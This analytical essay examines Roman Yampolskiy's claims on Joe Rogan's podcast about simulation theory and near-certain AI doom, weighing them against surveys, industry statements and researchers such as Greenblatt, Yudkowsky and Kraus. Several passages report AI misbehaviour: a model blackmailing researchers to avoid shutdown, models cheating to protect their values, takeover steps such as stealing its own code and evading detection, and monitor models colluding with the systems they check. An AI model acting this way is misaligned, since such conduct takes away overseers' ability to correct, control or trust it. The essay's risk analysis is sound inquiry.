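Yampolskiy told Rogan that he would be really surprised if this were the real world. His argument starts from two existing technologies, virtual reality and AI. Virtual reality keeps getting more convincing, and he expects it to eventually match the resolution of physics. AI developers are getting close to making intelligent agents, which may be conscious. If both become cheap, an ordinary person could run billions of simulated worlds full of such agents, and most minds would then live in simulations.

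Yampolskiy then argued that the interview itself was probably a simulation. He said he could commit right now to running a billion simulations of "this exact interview". That would make a billion and one versions of the conversation, all of which feel the same from inside. If each is equally likely to be yours, your chance of being in the original is one in a billion and one. He told Rogan that half the people who hear this argument think it is the dumbest in the world. He had also made it in *Hacking the Simulation* (2022), where he says that people could push the probability that they are in a simulation as close to 100 percent as they like by committing to run enough of them.

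They have a point, because a promise to run simulations creates no copies unless somebody keeps it. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the simulations ever run. If you first ask whether the copies exist and then which version you are, your chance of being simulated is just under 0.1 percent. Some philosophers instead give extra weight to possibilities that contain more people in your position, which makes the odds about a million to one in favor of your being simulated. The argument depends on either a reliable promise or that second way of counting, and Yampolskiy defended neither on air.

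Rogan objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to use so much computing power to bewilder "territorial apes" like us. Yampolskiy replied that we don't know what resources exist outside the simulation, and that our whole world might need no more computing power than a phone has. The simulation's purpose could be science, entertainment, or finding out which Starbucks coffee sells best. It could also be AI safety research, which would explain why we live in the decade when people are about to invent both artificial minds and virtual worlds.

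He also sees hints of a simulation in physics. He likened the speed of light to the speed at which a computer updates, and the effect of observation in quantum experiments to a game that draws only what a player looks at. These are analogies, and someone could probably describe any laws of physics in computing terms.

### Rogan's objection, and Bostrom's version

Rogan's main objection was that there must be a time before anyone invents such simulations, and we could assume that time is now. He argued that the history of computers, which we can trace from MS-DOS to the present, looks much more like that of a civilisation on its way to building a simulation than one already inside it.

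Yampolskiy agreed that this was possible but thought it statistically much less likely. He said a simulation of those thirty years would look the same from inside, and its inhabitants might have started with their memories already loaded. He told Rogan to consider fifteen billion years instead of thirty, and a multiverse where this had happened billions of times. That would answer the objection if it were true, but he had said a few minutes earlier that most multiverse theories can't be verified by experiment. When Rogan raised the objection again much later, Yampolskiy added that "before" and "after" may mean nothing outside our own universe.

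Rogan had spent much of a 2019 episode on the same point with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" set out the best-known version of the argument. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) calls it "Joe's notorious 'fourth option'". He replies that we could indeed be an early generation, but that simulated and unsimulated people can't tell which they are. If far more people are simulated than unsimulated, and everyone guesses that they belong to an early generation, almost everyone guesses wrong.

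It would be a fourth option because Bostrom's argument has three. He argues that at least one of these is true:

1. The human species very probably goes extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with vastly greater technological powers.
2. Posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning comes down to a formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated:

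f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, f_I is the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations and able to, and N is the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand gets there, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each of these runs a billion simulations. Then f_P × f_I × N is 10,000, and 99.99 percent of people like us are simulated. Because N could be so large, the fraction stays near 100 percent unless f_P or f_I is practically zero, which is what the first two options say. (The formula treats civilisations that run simulations as having had about as many people as the others. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for the argument in 2011.)

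Both men's arguments require that a computer can produce conscious experience, because otherwise a simulation would contain no one who could mistake it for reality. They also require that convincing simulations are feasible. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that they are nearly impossible, and Bostrom replied that a simulation only has to fill in what its inhabitants notice. Finally, both arguments require each of us to assume we are equally likely to be any of the people who share our experiences.

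Yampolskiy needs more than this because he asserts the third option, which Bostrom doesn't. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis "substantial probability" and usually avoids giving a number, though *Hacking the Simulation* lists his estimate as 20 to 50 percent and Elon Musk's as over 99.9999999 percent.

Yampolskiy has to reject the first two options to reach the third, and his views on AI make the first hard to reject. Bostrom points out that discovering a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation would make the first option more likely and the third less likely. Superintelligence as Yampolskiy describes it sounds very much like such a hazard. On air, his simplest candidate for the simulators was "future us", which fits poorly with his expectation that humanity has little future. He could answer that a superintelligence that had destroyed its makers might still simulate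 them, and in the 2022 paper he does say that our simulators are probably AIs. But then the argument depends on what an AI would choose to do, which he says nobody can predict.

### Personal universes

Yampolskiy connects simulation with AI safety through a proposal for satisfying eight billion people who want different things. In *Personal Universes* (2019), he splits the task into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first part, and sets aside how a computer would represent the values. He avoids the second part by giving each person a simulated universe that adapts to them, where they can be a king or a slave, visit other people's universes and undo anything they regret. He says they should probably forget that it is a simulation.

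This avoids a lot of compromise. As he told Fridman, two religions that claim one holy site could each have their own. But a superintelligence would have to run all these universes and protect the physical machines they run on. He told Rogan that "all we have to do" is control that superintelligence, which he says nobody can do. In the paper, he assumes a well-aligned AI. His proposal handles disagreement between people well, but it doesn't address the control problem.

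He also suggests there that earlier civilisations may already have carried out the plan, and thanks "all NPCs in this universe" (background characters in a video game). Our world doesn't obviously fit, because a universe built around its user's wishes shouldn't contain so much misery. Yampolskiy himself told Rogan that the suffering here shows the simulators don't care about it. Some people might choose a hard game, but that hardly explains why children suffer in it.

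Yampolskiy also links the two arguments through a test. He argues in *Hacking the Simulation* that if AI always escapes from the sealed environments people build for it, a superintelligence should be able to help us escape from the simulation. If it can't, containment must be possible. The journal Seeds of Science later published the paper as *How to Escape From the Simulation*. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody has established that AI is uncontainable in general. The boxes people expect to use let information through by design, because a box with no outside contact would be little use. A failed escape might show only that simulators far more capable than us can contain a superintelligence, which wouldn't help us contain one.

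Yampolskiy's argument to Rogan that superintelligence can't be controlled doesn't rely on our living in a simulation, so someone who finds the billion copies ridiculous can still accept it. Being in a simulation wouldn't make the danger unreal either, since he says that simulated pain still hurts. He also seems less sure that we live in a simulation than that superintelligence can't be controlled. In *We're Simulated. AI Is Conscious. And We Can't Win*, Jaimungal describes him as thinking that we are "probably" in a simulation, but as stating flatly that nobody can indefinitely control something smarter than they are.

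## The 99.9 percent figure, and the replies of sceptics and safety researchers

Rogan supplied the 99.9 percent figure on his show, and Yampolskiy accepted it rather than calculating one himself. Other versions are also in circulation. Lex Fridman, introducing his own interview, put Yampolskiy at "99.99 and many more nines". When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligence would destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy first asked over what time span, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Yampolskiy's immediate reply gave no number. He asked how likely people were to create the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and then go a century or more without one.

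By the end of the episode, Rogan was using lower odds of survival. In Speak's transcript, he asks about the 0.0001 percent chance of getting out of this, which is a thousandth of the 0.1 percent chance implied by the 99.9 percent figure. Yampolskiy didn't object to the lower figure. "That's actually me being wrong about my proofs," he said.

So the number seems to measure his confidence in an argument. That is a demanding way to reach 99.9 percent, because he has to be almost certain that the proofs are right and also that everyone dies if they are:

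P(doom) = P(proofs hold) × P(doom if they hold) + P(proofs fail) × P(doom if they fail)

Suppose Yampolskiy is 95 percent sure the proofs are correct, and puts the chance that everyone dies at 90 percent if they are and 20 percent if they aren't. His P(doom) would then be 86.5 percent. That is still very high, but it leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival, 135 times the chance implied by 99.9 percent. The proofs also support at most the claim that nobody can guarantee control, which is weaker than the claim that everyone will die.

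### Three things that have to happen

The probability that superintelligence kills everyone is the chance that somebody builds it, times the chance that people then lose control of it, times the chance that the loss of control then ends in extinction. If the product is 99.9 percent, none of the three can be lower than 99.9 percent. If they are all equal, each has to be about 99.97 percent.

Illustrative values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.7 multiply to about 62 percent. The 0.99 represents near-certainty about control, the part of the argument Yampolskiy has written most about. The other two values bring the product down, and he gave Rogan reasons to doubt both.

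Yampolskiy said that it isn't too late to stop. If he put the probability that somebody will build a superintelligence at 99.9 percent, then all the measures he recommended on air would together have at most a one in a thousand chance of preventing it. He probably means the figure to be conditional on superintelligence existing, which would avoid this problem, but Rogan's version didn't include that condition.

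He also said that people could lose control and be quite happy, like animals in a good zoo. If that is a serious possibility, a 99.9 percent chance of extinction is hard to justify. Perhaps he counts any permanent loss of control as doom. If so, the last factor drops out, and the number is "another way of saying" that control is impossible, as he told Rogan. But Rogan's listeners had just heard him talk about the chance that "humanity dies".

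### What the surveys found

Yampolskiy told Rogan that surveys of machine learning experts "right now" give a 30 percent P(doom). The obvious survey to check is the one by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. All of them had recently published at leading AI venues. None of the averages comes to 30 percent:

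| Probability that researchers gave to | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming AI that outdoes people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

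On the question about control, the middle half of the answers spans 29 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have said 29 percent or more. Yampolskiy's figure of 30 percent therefore describes the more worried end of the field. Three of these questions count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so they might well include his scenario of humans kept in a comfortable zoo, and the researchers' estimates of the chance that everyone dies should be lower still.

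These numbers are rough, however. Inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second row should be no higher than the first, but it is higher on both measures. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording probably explains the rest of the discrepancy. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and experts in AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting.

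The survey is also three years old. AI Impacts, which conducted it, ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the new results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) was still using the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. Its researchers put the same question to 241 language models, and almost all named loss of control as the likeliest cause. The models learned from what people write, so their answers are hardly independent of human opinion. Who is asked matters at least as much as when. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken.

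Some current and former lab staff now give numbers nearer to Yampolskiy's 30 percent, or well above it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says over 10 percent within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. His admission supports Yampolskiy's argument more than any of the percentages do, because the argument depends on nobody having a mechanism for control.

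### The industry leaders and the letter

Yampolskiy's claim that the leaders of AI companies are all "on record as saying this is gonna kill us" is about half right. He told Rogan to read the blog posts that Sam Altman wrote before running OpenAI, and they partly support him. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one in which Altman describes an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Altman has also called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

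But saying that something could kill us is different from saying that it will. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Elon Musk's estimates as 10 to 30 percent and puts Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the episode, at under 0.01 percent, so "all of them" is wrong too.

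He also said he thought 12,000 computer scientists had signed a letter saying that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The closest match is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't say the risks are equally dangerous, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that just over 350 experts and public figures signed it. Yampolskiy may have conflated it with the pause letter he signed two months earlier, which had far more signatories. His appeal to expert concern didn't depend on the larger number, since the signatories of the May statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

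### The sceptics

The replies that follow concern Yampolskiy's argument or close relatives of it. Their writers weren't responding to the Rogan episode.

Andreessen's charge of fearmongering, which Rogan raised, has some support among researchers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Yet 70 percent of those asked about safety research wanted society to give it more priority, so they can't have thought the concerns came entirely from misunderstanding.

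In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argues that AI is a machine and won't come alive and want to kill us any more than a toaster will. This is a poor argument, since a chess program isn't alive either and still plays as though it wants to win. He makes a better argument when he asks what observation would show that the pessimists are wrong. Yampolskiy doesn't have much of an answer, because he refuses to name a mechanism for extinction and says that any system that hasn't failed yet may still fail later.

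LeCun expects developers to build AI around objectives and guardrails that it can't override, and he doesn't think intelligence brings a wish to dominate. If he is right about the design, Yampolskiy is extrapolating from systems that will be obsolete before superintelligence arrives. But nobody has shown that such guardrails would hold against something much smarter than their designers, and the labs' current systems aren't built that way. A probability below 0.01 percent also requires LeCun to be at least as sure of an unbuilt design as Yampolskiy is of his proofs.

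According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. Yampolskiy made the opposite complaint to Rogan, that labs put most of their safety effort into stopping models from saying offensive things.

Another objection is that even if people lose control, they might not all die. Yampolskiy described one version to Rogan as his best guess at what Musk believes. In this version, an AI that works everything out from physics would be reasonably tolerant and would see no reason to destroy people, since they contain information. Yampolskiy replied that it might want to keep us around, "but in what state?" A few preserved samples would also keep the information.

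Ryan Greenblatt examines this possibility in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control. He agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would take very little, probably well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. A slight preference for doing so might therefore be enough, as might a deal with some other powerful being that cared about us. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that a small motive of this kind exists and is enough.

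Greenblatt then adds the chance that killing people would help an AI take over and the chance that it would want them dead. He estimates roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over, and he also expects about half the people alive at the time to die. Replacing 0.7 with 25 percent in the earlier example reduces the product from 62 percent to 22 percent. One commenter gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care about us even a little, which would put extinction at 85 percent or more. Both estimates are below 99.9 percent.

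### Worried, but for other reasons

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closest to Yampolskiy's pessimism. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods or understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

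Their reasoning differs from that of Yampolskiy, who thinks the problem has no solution. "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle," Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 post *AGI Ruin*. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example is a simple mathematical function that made neural networks with many layers work much better, but that researchers took decades to find and adopt. He expects alignment to have similarly simple solutions, but he expects us not to have them on the first try that counts.

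Others share the worry but stop short of near-certainty. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, puts the risk at about 50 percent. Hinton has said 10 percent within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50 percent. Yampolskiy told Rogan that Hinton was being "very modest" in calling it fifty-fifty, but Hinton may just be unsure. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", Axios reports. In that case, he said, "most people could die."

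On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss these risks in detail, some writers who are worried themselves criticise near-certainty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's odds of more than 98 percent. Its writer fears that overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible. That criticism would apply even more strongly to Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

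Kraus (2025) gives the fullest argument of this kind in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Kraus argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in seizing power, or what will happen before anyone builds such an AI. Kraus also points out that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI trying to take over might have to steal its own code, get into a biology lab and avoid detection by billions of people and other AI systems, and people can make each of those steps harder. Kraus doesn't side with the sceptics, though, and says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

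### What the latest systems show

Rogan told Yampolskiy that he got nervous when AI systems began to show signs of wanting to survive. He described Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, in which researchers planted false information about an affair and then told an AI system that they would shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair. Yampolskiy called this the correct answer in game theory. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way when researchers give it the motive and the means, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

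AI systems have become much more capable since then. In September 2026 Axios described dramatic leaps within a year in their autonomy, cyber capability and ability to speed up AI research. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic still has no plan for controlling superintelligence, safety work has not made comparable progress.

The evidence on training is mixed. Yampolskiy told Rogan that researchers "did manage to teach them certain values", which is more than a complete pessimist would expect. But if models also cheat to protect those values, as he said they do, developers will find it hard to correct mistakes in the values later. Training also leaves gaps, and Kraus notes that modern chatbots occasionally encourage delusional or suicidal thinking.

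Yampolskiy has a reasonable case that control isn't currently keeping pace with capability. But to get from even odds to 99.9 percent, someone needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if Yampolskiy is right as if he is wrong. The blackmail experiment falls far short of that, because we would also expect its result if control were difficult but possible. MIRI would have predicted it, and so would many people with a P(doom) of 10 percent.

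Tests of current AI systems can reveal failures and show which fixes work on those systems. In mid-2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded that existing systems weren't yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, and found no expert agreement on how likely one was. Good test results on such systems might not carry over to one that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on those results to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the change from one kind of system to the other should be so abrupt. If capability grows gradually, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, and have cheaper models watch the stronger ones for signs of malice.

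Yampolskiy accepts something similar for a smaller problem. He told Rogan that developers can stop AI systems from making up facts by having several of them check one another and vote, but added that "this is not the safety problem." He didn't say why the method wouldn't work for safety. The most likely reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares give, is that the systems doing the checking might collude with the one they are supposed to watch.
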